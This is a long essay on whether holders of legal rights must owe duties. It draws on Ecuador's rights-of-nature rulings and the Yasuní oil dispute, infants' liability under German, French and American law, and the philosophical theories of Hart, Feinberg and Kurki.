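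The ministry should therefore have refused the registration. This is an example of correlativity, because the forest's right to exist matched a duty on the ministry not to issue a permit. It was a conduct duty, and the ministry could have obeyed it because its officials can read a scientific report and act on it.

Some damage had already happened. Ministry inspectors found a new trail about 1.5 kilometres long, wider in places than the permitted 1.5 metres, with about 100 square metres of vegetation cleared.

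#### What the court ordered

The court confirmed the annulment of the environmental registration and the water permits, and it banned mining and all other extraction in the forest. It addressed its remaining orders to various institutions.

| Who received the order | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| ENAMI and its partner companies | Stop all activity in the forest, remove anything they had built, and replant the cleared areas at their own expense |
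| Environment ministry | Protect the forest; promote a management plan drawn up with local people within six months; revise the rules on environmental and water permits within a year; train its permit staff within 90 days |
| Ombudsman's Office | Inspect the forest and report on whether the ban on extraction is working |
| Judiciary Council | Circulate the judgment among lawyers within 30 days |
| All authorities whose decisions affect nature | Guarantee the rights of nature in those decisions |

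The judgment annulled the registration and the water permits but did not cancel the mining concessions. Cepeda-Hanley goes further and writes that the failure to consult made the concessions legally invalid. In practice the difference is small inside the forest, where the ban stops a concession holder from using its concession.

Besides violations of the forest's rights, the court found violations of the neighbouring communities' rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation. It held that the lack of consultation was enough to void the registration, so the permit might have been voided even if forests had no rights. But a ministry can correct a failure to consult by holding a consultation and reissuing the permit. The ban on extraction, which rests mainly on the danger to the forest and its species, is harder to get around.

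#### How the judges voted

Seven judges supported the ruling and two, Carmen Corral Ponce and Teresa Nuques Martínez, dissented. Four of the seven wrote separately. One of them, Enrique Herrería Bonnet, worried that a test based on uncertainty could block activities the country needs, because complete scientific certainty about an ecosystem is never available. He would have looked instead for credible signs of grave harm, which he thought were present at Los Cedros.

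Corral Ponce accepted that the constitution gives nature rights, but objected to how the majority applied them. Mining is an old industry with well-known effects, so in her view the authorities should manage those effects through impact studies and monitoring, under the principle of prevention, and keep precaution for dangers that nobody yet understands. She also thought it unfair to penalise the companies for lacking detailed studies that the law did not require at the exploration stage, and would have given them time to produce some. She pointed out that article 407 allows extraction even in national protected areas if the government obtains a declaration of national interest.

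Her complaint about fairness has some merit, since ENAMI had followed the procedure the ministry gave it. But the complaint is properly about the ministry, whose procedure did not include checking whether the forest could survive the project. The judges disagreed about how much the forest's right requires of other people, not about whether the forest owed something in return for its protection.

### Three other cases

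Ten years before Los Cedros, a provincial court in Loja became the first court anywhere to enforce an ecosystem's constitutional rights, according to Cepeda-Hanley. A road project had dumped rubble in the Vilcabamba River without permits or an environmental assessment, and foreign plaintiffs sued the provincial government on the river's behalf. The court put the burden of proof on the party causing the risk, and the government lost because it could not prove that the project would not permanently damage the ecosystem. The court banned further dumping and ordered a clean-up plan, but the local government largely ignored the ruling.

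In the mangroves case, also in 2021, the Constitutional Court reviewed part of Ecuador's environmental code. It held that public infrastructure may go ahead in mangroves only with proof that it will not disrupt how the ecosystem works. The earlier case had dealt with a single project, but here the court used nature's rights to limit what a law can allow. It also established, as it recalled in Los Cedros, that the general rights of nature can belong to a specific holder such as a mangrove forest. There was no particular site to clean up, so compliance depends on how officials handle each later project.

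The Estrellita case of 2022, named after a monkey, extended these rights, previously held by ecosystems and species, to individual animals. This gives people a more demanding duty, because harming one monkey may violate its rights even if it makes no difference to the survival of its species. Cepeda-Hanley reports that Ecuador still has no specific legislation on the rights of nature, which leaves judges to work out what such a duty requires.

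Lower courts have not always followed the Constitutional Court. In 2022 the provincial court in Loja refused to protect the Fierro Urco wetland, reasoning that Los Cedros was about a forest. That distinction is hard to defend, since the precautionary test depends on the risk to an ecosystem, whether forest or wetland.

The Los Cedros orders had mixed results. Mining in the forest stopped, but Cepeda-Hanley reports that the environment ministry failed to improve its licensing process or to take the measures needed to preserve fragile ecosystems. Checking whether a ministry has changed how it decides on permits is much harder than checking whether a company has left a forest. Following the orders to the ministry would have also helped forests that nobody has gone to court for.

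### New laws and old oil wells

In July 2025 President Daniel Noboa dissolved the environment ministry, which had more duties under the Los Cedros judgment than any other institution, and moved its functions to the ministry responsible for energy and mines. That ministry now has to protect forests while promoting the industries that want to dig in them.

That November, more than 60% of voters rejected Noboa's proposal for a constituent assembly, which would have written a new constitution. The result kept articles 71 to 74 in force, but it is weak evidence that voters wanted to protect them. Cepeda-Hanley notes that a plan to allow foreign military bases attracted the strongest opposition.

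The government then turned to ordinary legislation. On 26 February 2026 the National Assembly voted 77 to 70 for a mining and energy law that replaces environmental licences for mining projects with "simplified authorizations". In the Los Cedros case, the judges had criticised an automatic permit and told the ministry to make its rules stricter, so the new law appears to move in the opposite direction. A group of water defenders challenged the law in the Constitutional Court on 3 March, alleging more than 24 breaches of the constitution. On 16 March a second coalition asked the court to suspend the law while it considered the case, and Indigenous organisations from the Amazon filed another challenge in April. The litigation was continuing in mid-2026.

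#### The Yasuní vote

The clearest failure to perform a duty concerns oil extraction in Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon. One of Ecuador's main oil fields, Block 43, lies partly inside the park. In an August 2023 referendum, 58.95% of voters chose to leave the block's oil in the ground (Prensa Latina, 2025). According to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025), the Constitutional Court had already ruled that a vote in favour would require the government to stop extraction immediately and shut every well by 31 August 2024.

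The block has 247 wells. Human Rights Watch found that the government claimed to have closed five of them in 2024, while media reports put the number at ten. Juan Bay, the president of the Waorani Nation, also said ten in an interview published in May, Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuní oil drilling* (2026). At that rate, closing the rest would take decades. The government first proposed to finish in 2029. Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that the plan it has since submitted to the Constitutional Court would run until 2034, and that extraction was continuing in August.

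Since the vote, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has found that the oil block violated the rights of two Indigenous peoples, the Tagaeri and the Taromenane, and ordered Ecuador to close it by March 2026. That deadline has also passed. In November 2025 Yasunidos, the collective that campaigned for the referendum, asked the Constitutional Court to enforce the result (Human Rights Watch, *Ecuadorian Rights Group Files Case to Enforce Amazon Oil Referendum*, 2025).

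Because the duty to close the wells comes from a referendum and the international judgment protects people, the delay is only indirect evidence about article 71. But in practice the forest is in the same position whichever rule the government is breaking.

### Depending on other people's duties

Every claim-right depends on somebody else performing a duty. If that person fails, a competent adult can usually respond. A tenant whose landlord will not repair the roof, for example, can complain, sue or, in some places, withhold rent. Nature in Ecuador has no duties to withhold, and it cannot complain or sue without help. Its rights therefore protect it only to the extent that officials respect them or other people act when officials fail.

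The people who defend the park can be put under pressure too. In April 2026, according to Cepeda-Hanley, Ecuador's electoral tribunal fined Yasunidos $18,000 over a $10 discrepancy in its referendum accounts. Amnesty International calls the penalties against the group's members disproportionate. Whatever the merits of the case, the fine leaves a volunteer group with less money to go to court, and the park has no budget of its own to make up the difference.

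Giving nature duties would not solve this problem. The Waorani have duties under article 83, and they also have votes, lawyers and leaders. *Bloque 43-ITT* (López, 2026) reports that a large group of them marched in Puyo in August 2026 to demand the closure of Block 43. The wells were still operating. A rights holder that can act has more ways to press the State to perform its duties, but the State can still refuse.

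A permanent representative with its own money, like the one in New Zealand, would at least make violations less likely to go unchallenged. Article 86 of Ecuador's constitution also requires judges to order the dismissal of public servants who fail to comply with a ruling in a constitutional case, but this is another duty that someone other than nature has to perform.

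## Infants, with rights from birth and duties in stages

A newborn depends on other people to enforce its rights, as a forest in Ecuador does. But a baby can also own a house and owe tax on the rent, and most babies grow into people who can obey rules. Whether an infant owes anything depends on its age, its property and the branch of law.

### What a newborn has

Under section 1 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002), a human being's legal capacity begins "on the completion of birth". The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zivilrechtliche Grundlagen der Vermögensverwaltung für Minderjährige* (2022), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, explains that legal capacity is the ability to hold both rights and duties. From birth, a German baby therefore has the same basic legal status as an adult.

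The baby's claim-rights are extensive. Anyone who carelessly injures it or damages its property must pay it compensation. It has a right against its parents to an upbringing without violence. If a careless driver kills its father before it is born, the child can later claim from the driver the support its father would have owed it.

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, adopted in 1989, covers everyone under 18, except where a country's law sets an earlier age of majority. It gives a newborn rights to life, a name, registration at birth, health care and protection from violence. Article 2 places the matching duty on governments, which must "respect and ensure" these rights. The convention does not make a child's rights conditional on good behaviour.

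### How adults act in a child's name

A baby's parents normally represent it. If the parents have died or lost custody, a guardian takes over. The role resembles that of Te Pou Tupua for the Whanganui River.

German law restricts what parents can do with their child's property. They may not give it away, except as gifts that morality or decency calls for. They need the family court's approval to sell the child's land, and they must normally give the court an inventory if the child inherits more than €15,000. A mother cannot buy a flat on her baby's behalf from the baby's grandmother, because her loyalties might conflict, so the court appoints someone else to act for the baby.

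The parents have more freedom in one respect than Te Pou Tupua, which must act only in the river's interests. If the child's property earns more than is needed to maintain it and support the child, section 1649 lets the parents spend the surplus on supporting themselves and the child's siblings, as long as this is fair given the family's finances.

### Criminal law

Criminal law comes closest to the usual picture of infants. The convention asks every country to set a minimum age of criminal responsibility. In a definition that the Atlas of Torture reproduces, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, regards anyone below that age as legally unable to commit a crime. On this view, a toddler who takes a toy from a shop has committed no crime, rather than a theft that the law forgives.

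Countries disagree about the age.

- *England and Wales* set it at 10.
- *Scotland* sets it at 12.
- *France* presumes that children under 13 lack the necessary understanding, but a prosecutor can try to prove otherwise.
- *Germany* sets it at 14.
- *Sweden* has traditionally used 15.

The committee's *General comment No. 24 on children's rights in the child justice system* (2019) encourages countries to set the minimum age of criminal responsibility at 14 or higher. Australia's Northern Territory cut its minimum from 12 to 10 in October 2024. The Australian Capital Territory raised its minimum from 12 to 14 in July 2025, with exceptions for the most serious offences. In 2025 the Swedish government proposed lowering the age to 13 for serious crimes.

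These changes show two reasons for exempting children. A newborn cannot understand or follow any rule, so a criminal prohibition could not guide it. A 13-year-old can understand that stealing is wrong, but Germany still exempts 13-year-olds because it considers prosecution a bad way to deal with someone that young. Only the newborn's exemption is evidence about rights holders who cannot bear conduct duties.

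The convention also treats the exemption as temporary. Article 40, reproduced in CRIN's *Article 40*, requires governments to treat a child accused of a crime in a way that strengthens the child's respect for other people's rights. They must also take into account the aim of the child "assuming a constructive role in society".

### Civil wrongs

If a four-year-old puts out a friend's eye with a stick, the friend needs medical care whether or not the child understood the danger. Civil courts therefore have a reason to consider more than whether the child was to blame. The United States, Germany and France have very different rules on when a young child is liable.

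#### Brian Dailey and the lawn chair

American judges often rely on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its third edition, a child under five cannot be negligent. A court generally compares the conduct of a child aged five or older with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience.

That rule does not cover intentional harm. In July 1951 Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, was in Ruth Garratt's back yard in Washington State. According to the trial court, he moved a lawn chair a few feet and sat in it, then noticed that Garratt was about to sit where the chair had been. He tried to push it back under her but was too small to get it there in time. Garratt fell and broke her hip, and she sued him.

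The trial judge found that Brian had not meant to hurt Garratt or play a prank, and dismissed the case. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back because that finding did not settle whether he had committed battery. Battery requires an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact, but a person who knows that such contact is "substantially certain" to happen has that intention, even without wanting to do harm. If Brian knew when he moved the chair that Garratt would try to sit there, he was liable. The trial judge then found that he did know, and awarded Garratt $11,000.

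The judges gave Brian no exemption for his age. They wrote that, "whether five or fifty-five", he could be liable only if he had committed some wrongful act. But his age mattered indirectly, because a younger child is less likely to know where somebody is about to sit. A newborn could never know this, so it could never be liable under this test. The case suggests that a child can have a conduct duty well before it can be prosecuted, but only once it can understand what is going on around it.

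#### Germany's fixed ages and its "millionaires' paragraph"

Brian would have escaped ordinary liability in Germany. Under section 828 of the Civil Code, a child under seven is not responsible for damage, even damage caused on purpose. Children aged seven to 17 are responsible unless they lacked the insight to recognise their responsibility.

Children under ten have a further exemption for accidents involving motor vehicles, unless they caused the harm intentionally. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) read this exemption narrowly in *VI ZR 335/03* (2004), where a nine-year-old racing on a skateboard carelessly fell off and the board hit a properly parked car. The court held that the exemption applies only where the particular dangers of motor traffic have put the child in a difficult situation.

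When a small child does harm, the obvious people for the victim to sue are the parents. Section 832 makes them pay unless they supervised the child properly or proper supervision would not have prevented the damage. The standard is not very strict. Fischer (2025), in *Billigkeitshaftung nach § 829 BGB*, quotes a ruling that lets parents leave a five-year-old with no history of trouble to play outside if they check every 15 to 30 minutes. If the child causes damage between checks, the victim may have no claim against anybody at fault.

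Section 829 covers some of these cases. It can make a blameless child pay because fairness requires it. Lawyers call it the "millionaires' paragraph", and Fischer sets out several conditions:

- An adult who did the same thing would have been at fault.
- The victim cannot obtain compensation from a supervisor, either because the supervisor is not liable or because the supervisor has no money.
- Fairness positively requires payment and does not merely permit it. The courts look for a considerable gap in wealth between the child and the victim, and also consider matters such as how serious the injury is.
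- The child keeps enough for reasonable support.

Suppose a four-year-old who has inherited €2 million blinds a playmate from a poor family. A court could order the child to pay some or all of the cost. If the child had nothing, a court would usually order nothing, although judges have sometimes taken the parents' wealth into account. Fischer points out that counting the parents' wealth undermines the rule that released them from liability. Courts have also held that compulsory liability insurance can help establish that the child must pay at all, whereas voluntary insurance affects only the amount.

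Fischer observes that, without section 829, the victim of a small child would be in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster. If the Whanganui River washes away a farmer's fences, the farmer is in that position. Section 829 moves part of the loss onto a child who can afford it. The duty to pay depends so heavily on wealth that it resembles an ownership duty, even though it arises only after a harmful act.

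In Germany, section 832 makes parents pay for damage that their child "unlawfully" causes. This wording gives some support to the objection that small children do have conduct duties and the law simply excuses them for breaking those duties. If so, such a duty could not influence what a one-year-old does, but it gives other people a standard for deciding who should pay.

#### The French rulings of 1984

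French courts used to reason that fault requires an ability to tell right from wrong, so a very young child could not be at fault. This often left the victim with nothing, because the parents were liable only if the child was. According to mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Ass. Plén., 9 mai 1984*, a French legal commentary, this became hard to defend because someone injured by a child is no better off than someone injured by an adult, and because children had become more independent.

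On 9 May 1984 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, changed its approach in a group of rulings. One of them, *Gabillet v. Noye*, concerned three-year-old Eric Gabillet, who was sitting on an improvised see-saw with a stick in his hand. The see-saw broke, and as Eric fell the stick put out the eye of his friend Philippe Noye. The court held Eric liable under a rule about harm from things in a person's charge. According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Tort Law — Responsibility for things — Minors*, the lower court did not need to check whether Eric could foresee the consequences of what he did.

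In *Fullenwarth v. Felten* (1984), the Cour de cassation upheld a father's liability after his seven-year-old shot an arrow from a home-made bow towards a friend and put out the friend's eye. The same day, the court ruled on the case of a five-year-old girl killed by a car as she crossed the road. It allowed the compensation for her death to be reduced because of her own fault, without asking whether she could have understood the danger.

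On 13 December 2002 the court went further, holding that parents who live with their child are liable whenever the child's act directly causes harm, even if the child did nothing wrong, according to CNAPE's *Responsabilité des parents du fait de leur enfant, même non fautif* (2002). Parents can escape liability only by showing that the victim was at fault or that there was *force majeure*, an event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. The child can be liable too. In a case that reached the Cour de cassation in 2014, *Civ. 2e, 11 sept. 2014, n° 13-16.897*, an appeal court had ordered a minor to pay jointly with his parents.

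The table shows how the three countries would deal with the four-year-old and the stick.

| | Does the child have to pay? | Do the parents have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Not for carelessness; in most states yes for intentional harm, if the child knew enough | Usually only if they were careless themselves, or if a state law makes them pay for deliberate harm |
| **Germany** | Only if fairness requires it, usually because the child is much richer than the victim | Yes, unless they supervised properly or supervision would not have helped |
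| **France** | Yes, even if the child could not foresee the harm | Yes, unless *force majeure* or the victim's fault excuses them |

The French rulings contradict the statement that infants owe nothing, since a court held a three-year-old liable. They are much weaker evidence that three-year-olds have duties of conduct. Eric could not have obeyed a rule about holding sticks on see-saws. The court did not ask whether he could, because it was deciding who should bear the cost of Philippe's injury.

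### Contracts and tax

Infants rarely owe money under contracts they make themselves. In Germany, a child under seven cannot make a binding contract. From seven, most contracts need the parents' consent, but children can make small purchases with their pocket money, according to the town of Gerlingen's guide to legal ages.

English law makes an exception for necessities. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a child who receives necessary goods must pay a reasonable price for them, which may be lower than the agreed price. The goods must suit the child's way of life and meet an actual need at the time. In a 1908 case, a tailor sued a Cambridge student, still legally a minor, who had ordered clothes including eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had enough clothes. The rule benefits children as well as sellers, since a shopkeeper who could never recover the price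 might refuse to supply a child who needed a coat.

Contracts that the parents make in the child's name and the parents' dealings with public authorities are more likely to leave the child with a debt. In *B 4 AS 12/14 R* (2014), Germany's Federal Social Court (BSG) considered an agency's claim to recover welfare benefits it had paid by mistake. A child in the household can owe its own share of the repayment, and the law can attribute to the child a parent's fault in dealing with the agency.

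Tax has no minimum age, so a baby with enough income owes income tax.

### A newborn who inherits a house

Suppose Mia, born in Cologne in 2026, inherits a rented house from her grandmother when she is two weeks old. Her parents are both alive. For inheritance tax, the house is valued at €300,000 after deductions. The tenant pays €24,000 a year in rent, and the yearly costs, including depreciation, are €8,000.

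#### Who owes the tax?

German inheritance tax falls on the person who inherits, which here is Mia. A grandchild whose parent is still alive can receive €200,000 tax-free, and the remaining €100,000 is taxed at 11%, so she owes €11,000.

She also owes income tax. Her profit from the rent is €16,000 a year, and the first €12,348 of income was tax-free in 2026. The tax on the remaining €3,652 is a few hundred euros. Germany's Fiscal Code requires her parents to file her returns and pay her taxes out of the money they manage for her. They don't owe the tax themselves, although they can become personally liable if they seriously neglect these tasks.

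#### Who has to repair the roof?

Mia became the landlord when her grandmother died, so she has to keep the house fit to live in. Her parents choose a roofer and sign the contract in her name. Under section 1649, income from the property goes first to its proper management, so the rent is spent on the roof before Mia's nappies. If her parents reasonably pay the roofer from their own savings, they can ask to be repaid from hers.

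#### Whose money pays an injured tenant?

Now suppose a balcony railing gives way and the tenant falls, suffering losses of €60,000. Mia's parents knew the railing was loose but kept putting off the repair.

The tenant has a contract with Mia. Under the Civil Code, a person who owes something under a contract is liable for a legal representative's fault as if it were their own. Mia's parents were careless, so she owes the €60,000. Any insurance on the house would pay first, and the rest would come from her savings, the rent or, as a last resort, the house.

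The tenant might also rely on section 836, which makes the possessor of land pay when part of a badly maintained building breaks off and injures someone. Mia is the possessor, since possession passes to the heir. But liability under section 836 depends on fault, and a baby cannot be at fault. Fischer lists section 836 among the provisions for which a court can instead apply section 829 and ask whether fairness requires the baby to pay.

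The parents could also be liable to the tenant for their own carelessness. Mia might have a claim against them too, but the standard under section 1664 is low. Parents need only take the care they usually take in their own affairs.

The law also protects Mia from starting adult life with a debt she cannot pay. Suppose a worse accident just before her 18th birthday causes €400,000 in uninsured losses. On her birthday, the house and her savings are worth €310,000. Section 1629a lets her limit her liability to that amount, so the tenant cannot take the remaining €90,000 from her future wages. The Bundestag introduced this limit to satisfy a May 1986 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court. The limit covers debts from inheritances as well as debts that parents create. Parents can also turn down an estate that has more debts than assets on the child's behalf, usually with the family court's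 approval.

Mia's duties, like the river's, come with her property, and other people perform them. Her parents have the conduct duties, such as dealing with the loose railing, but she bears much of the cost if they fail.

### Duties to family and community

Some laws give children duties. Article 31 of the African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, which the Organisation of African Unity adopted in 1990, gives every child responsibilities towards family, society and the state. These include working for the cohesion of the family, respecting parents and elders, helping them when they need it, and serving the national community. The duties are "subject to his age and ability", so they grow with the child, and a newborn has none.

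A duty to respect elders could give an abusive adult an excuse to demand obedience. But the charter separately protects children from abuse. Article 31 also does not make any right depend on performing these duties, so a ten-year-old who refuses to help a grandparent still has a right to go to school.

Under section 1618a of the German Civil Code, parents and children "owe each other assistance and respect". Section 1619 requires a child who lives at home and whose parents support it to help in the household and the family business in a way that suits its strength. These are conduct duties, even though a parent is unlikely to sue to enforce them, and a child can begin to perform them long before it is old enough to make contracts or be tried for a crime.

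### Adults who permanently lack capacity

Most children grow out of their exemptions. Some adults never become able to follow rules, for example because of a profound intellectual disability from birth, and others lose that ability through dementia or a brain injury. Both groups keep their rights. Universität Siegen's *Die Geschäftsfähigkeit*, a set of teaching notes on German law, explains that people who cannot make contracts still have legal capacity, whatever their level of understanding. Grigoleit's *BGB Allgemeiner Teil* describes how a court-appointed carer can represent such an adult as parents represent a child.

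Adults with severe dementia have duties much like an infant's. They owe tax on rent from a house they own. Section 827 of the German Civil Code frees people from responsibility for harm they do while unconscious or in a mental state that rules out free will, but section 829 can still make them pay compensation if fairness requires it. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people who cannot make a contract to pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services they receive.

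American negligence law treats young children and adults with mental disabilities differently. Under the Restatement, an adult's mental disability does not lower the standard of care. A court could therefore find an adult with the understanding of a four-year-old negligent for an act that would not make a four-year-old negligent. One justification is that an injured person should not bear the loss, but the result is harsh on someone who could not have taken more care.

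Under rules like Germany's, adults who permanently lack capacity are stronger evidence than infants against the same-holder claim, the idea that whoever holds rights must also owe duties. A defender of the claim can say that infants are given rights in anticipation of duties they will owe later, which is why Ross hesitated over infants. This is harder to defend for a baby with a fatal illness, who will never owe a conduct duty but has the same rights as any other baby. The defender can reply that the law makes rules for the usual case, and babies usually grow up.

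This reply doesn't work for an adult who has lacked capacity since birth, because that person will never acquire duties. An adult with dementia is a slightly weaker counterexample, since a defender could say that decades of obeying the law earned the rights that remain. For the adult who never had capacity, the defender has to appeal to something other than that person's past or future, such as the duties of human beings in general.

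An adult who has never had capacity, and who has no property or debts, may owe no duties. This adult is a counterexample to the same-holder claim if the claim requires every rights holder to actually owe a duty, but not if a rights holder need only be capable of owing one, because the adult could inherit a house and owe tax on it. If the claim requires a conduct duty, the adult would still be a counterexample after inheriting the house, since the carer would have to do everything the law requires of its owner.

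## Must a holder of rights be able to owe duties?

In German, English and American law, an adult who has lacked capacity since birth has rights and may owe no duties. Someone who thinks that a holder of rights must be able to owe duties could answer that lawyers use the word "right" loosely here. On this view, such an adult is protected by other people's duties but doesn't have rights in the full sense. Whether this answer works depends on what a right does for its holder.

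### Rights as control

Legal theorists mostly agree about the structure of rights, including that one party's claim-right is paired with another party's duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree much more about what rights do for the people who have them. *Rights* (Nino 1992) traces this disagreement to two German jurists, Savigny and Jhering. One side sees a right as a choice that the law respects, and the other as an interest that the law protects.

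On the first view, now known as the will theory, a right is control over somebody else's duty. Its most prominent defender, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955), gave an example in *Are there any natural rights?* Suppose a man promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. The mother benefits, but Hart thought that the right belongs to the friend, who can release the man from the promise.

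Hart later described this control in more detail for legal rights. A householder who has hired a painter can call off the job. If the painter never turns up, the householder can sue or let the matter drop. If the painter then owes compensation, the householder can forgive the debt.

A newborn can do none of these things, and Hart accepted the consequence in 1955. He wrote that it is wrong to mistreat babies and animals, and that people have a duty not to, but that talk of a baby's "right" only adds confusion.

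The will theory comes close to supporting the same-holder claim. To release someone from a duty, or to decide whether to enforce it, a person has to understand what the duty is. Anyone who can do that can probably follow a rule as well. So roughly the same beings would be able to hold rights and to owe conduct duties. But being able to owe duties doesn't mean actually owing them, since an absolute monarch could control everyone else's duties and owe none.

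#### Children as a test case

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick rejected the will theory in *Children's Rights: A Test-Case for Theories of Rights* (1976), using newborns as a counterexample. He argued that children plainly have a right to care, so a theory that implies otherwise must be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* points out that a convinced will theorist can reverse this argument. If the theory is true and children cannot choose, then children have no rights. Adults would still have to feed and protect them, because not every duty has to match a right.

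Hart later took a less drastic course and allowed a representative to make choices for the child until the child can make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three difficulties with this approach. Someone has to select the representative, and it is unclear whether the best candidate is the parent or whoever would best predict the child's choices. The representative is supposed to choose as the child would, but a two-week-old has never chosen anything, so there is little evidence of what the child would choose. And if the representative has a duty to the child to choose this way, some third party must be able to enforce that duty.

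The representative also has no control over some of a child's rights. Parents can decide whether to sue a driver who damages their baby's pram, but neither they nor anyone else can waive their duty to feed the baby.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner, another will theorist, asks whether it matters if the rights belong to children or to the adults who would best protect them. It matters when the child and the adult have different interests, as when a mother wants to buy a flat for her baby from the baby's grandmother. If the right were the mother's, a court would have no reason to appoint someone else to act for the baby.

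### Rights as protection

MacCormick preferred the interest theory. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a being has a right if some aspect of its well-being is a good enough reason to put someone else under a duty. Hitting a baby makes it worse off, which is a good enough reason for a duty not to hit it. The baby doesn't have to understand the duty, enforce it or owe anything similar in return. The interest theory therefore gives no support to the same-holder claim.

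Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that a being can have rights without being able to owe duties. The American lawyer John Chipman Gray had held that animals can have neither rights nor duties, because they are not moral agents. Feinberg agreed about the duties, since nobody can reason with a dog about its responsibilities or rely on its promise. But he rejected the usual argument against animal rights, which was that an animal cannot go to court or understand that someone has violated its rights. Babies cannot do these things either, and courts enforce their rights through other people.

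Feinberg then considered whether anyone can represent a client who gives no instructions. He distinguished two kinds of agent. A mouthpiece passes on what the client has decided, so is useless to a client who cannot decide. An expert, such as a trustee, uses independent judgment on the client's behalf. This role requires great skill from the agent but almost nothing from the client, who can be a baby or, in Feinberg's view, a dog with an inheritance.

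But a representative needs interests to represent. Feinberg concluded that the beings who can have rights are exactly those who have, or can have, interests, because nobody can act on behalf of a thing without interests, or benefit or harm it for its own sake.

Newborns pass this test, though not easily. Feinberg thought that interests are made out of desires and aims, which require at least simple beliefs, and a baby a few hours old may have no beliefs. He replied that a newborn can feel pain, which may be enough by itself to give it interests. It is also rapidly acquiring the abilities it lacks, so a representative can protect the interests it will soon have.

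The second answer needs a limit because almost anything is potentially almost anything else, and Feinberg added an appendix to look for one. Orange powder is potential orange juice, but with enough cement it is also a potential building block. One way to exclude the building block is to ask which ingredient matters most to the result, since the cement matters more to the block than the powder does. The answer about pain avoids this problem because it depends only on what the baby can already feel.

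The test excludes some people whom the law protects. Feinberg held that a patient with irreversible brain damage, who will never again be aware of anything, no longer has interests and so cannot have rights. He admitted that this conclusion was shocking, but added that there might be many other reasons to treat the patient as if the rights remained. The law treats such patients as holders of rights, so Feinberg's theory fits the law on infants better than the law on permanently unconscious people.

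### Why a river is harder than an infant

Neither of Feinberg's answers for newborns applies to a river like the Whanganui, which cannot feel pain and will not develop desires.

Feinberg thought people may have a duty to preserve a beautiful wilderness or the Taj Mahal, but that it made no sense to speak of a duty to help or comfort either. Similarly, he thought a tree needs sunlight only in the way a car needs petrol, to keep functioning, and an empty tank is no misfortune for the car. He also denied rights to whole species, because individual elephants want things and the species does not. He treated companies and states differently, because human officers act for them and their interests can be reduced to their members' interests.

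Other philosophers have tried to extend his principle. William Godfrey-Smith argued that it covers trees, rainforests, soils and species. *Reply to William Godfrey-Smith* answers that sentient animals have experiences and plants do not, so the principle extends only to sentient animals.

The two theories sort the main cases as follows.

| | Can it hold rights on the will theory? | Can it hold rights on the interest theory? |
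|---|---|---|
| **Competent adult** | Yes | Yes |
| **Infant** | Only if a representative's choices count | Yes |
| **Permanently unconscious adult** | Only if a representative's choices count | No, according to Feinberg |
| **Elephant** | Only if a representative's choices count | Yes |
| **Company** | Yes, through its officers | Yes, if its members' interests count |
| **River** | Only if a representative's choices count, and it will never make its own | Disputed |

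#### Kurki's argument

The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki has made the most developed case against legal personhood for rivers. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, holds that bodies of water are not legal persons, whatever a legislature or court declares, because they are not "of ultimate value". Something has ultimate value if its value does not derive from its value to anyone else. A painting with no practical use may be worth keeping, but only because it matters to people, who matter in their own right. Kurki attributes ultimate value only to sentient beings, which can have experiences.

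Kurki also distinguishes two sides of legal personhood. A passive legal person has the protections the law gives an infant. She can own property and nobody can own her, the law strongly protects her life and body, and a representative can sue in her name if someone injures her. An active legal person can also make contracts and manage her own affairs, and courts can hold her responsible for what she does. A competent adult is both passive and active, but Kurki holds that passive personhood alone is enough to make a baby a legal person.

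Kurki argues that a river is neither an active nor a passive legal person. It cannot be an active one because it does not intend or foresee anything when it floods, and it could not understand a contract. If villagers promised a river some goats in exchange for rising to a certain height, it would make no sense to ask whether the river had foreseen a drought.

The argument about the passive side is more controversial. A person who violates a claim-right wrongs its holder. A guardian who steals a baby's savings wrongs the baby, who has a stake in what happens to the money. A person who lets a pot plant die may wrong its owner, but not the plant, which has no stake in what happens to it. Kurki thinks rivers are like the plant in this respect.

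One objection is that the law determines what counts as a legal person, and New Zealand's Parliament has declared that the river is one. Kurki replies by imagining a country whose corrupt rulers declare a spaghetti monster a legal person and appoint themselves as its representatives, so that they can collect public money in its name. A judge might have to apply the rules about the monster's bank account, but a scholar explaining those rules would still say that the rulers held the money.

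On this view, "Te Awa Tupua" names a set of rights and duties that people administer, much like a trust or a foundation. Te Pou Tupua administers them for the sentient beings that depend on the river. The landing-stage debt would still come out of the same funds. Kurki doesn't oppose such laws and accepts that calling the river a person may have symbolic value. But his reading gives up the idea that mattered most to Whanganui Iwi, that people can have obligations to the river itself. He also concedes that permanently comatose people are a difficult case for his view.

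#### Ecosystems with interests

Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, sets out the reasoning that Kurki and others use against nature's rights in four steps:

1. Only a thing with interests can hold rights.
2. Only a thing that can be better or worse off has interests.
3. Only a sentient thing can be better or worse off.
4. Rivers and forests are not sentient.

If all four are true, rivers and forests cannot hold rights. A defender of nature's rights has to reject at least one of them.

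Some people would reject the fourth, drawing on traditions such as the Māori view of a river as a living ancestor. Williams thinks people outside such traditions would be very hard to persuade, since a river has no nervous system and does not avoid things that damage it.

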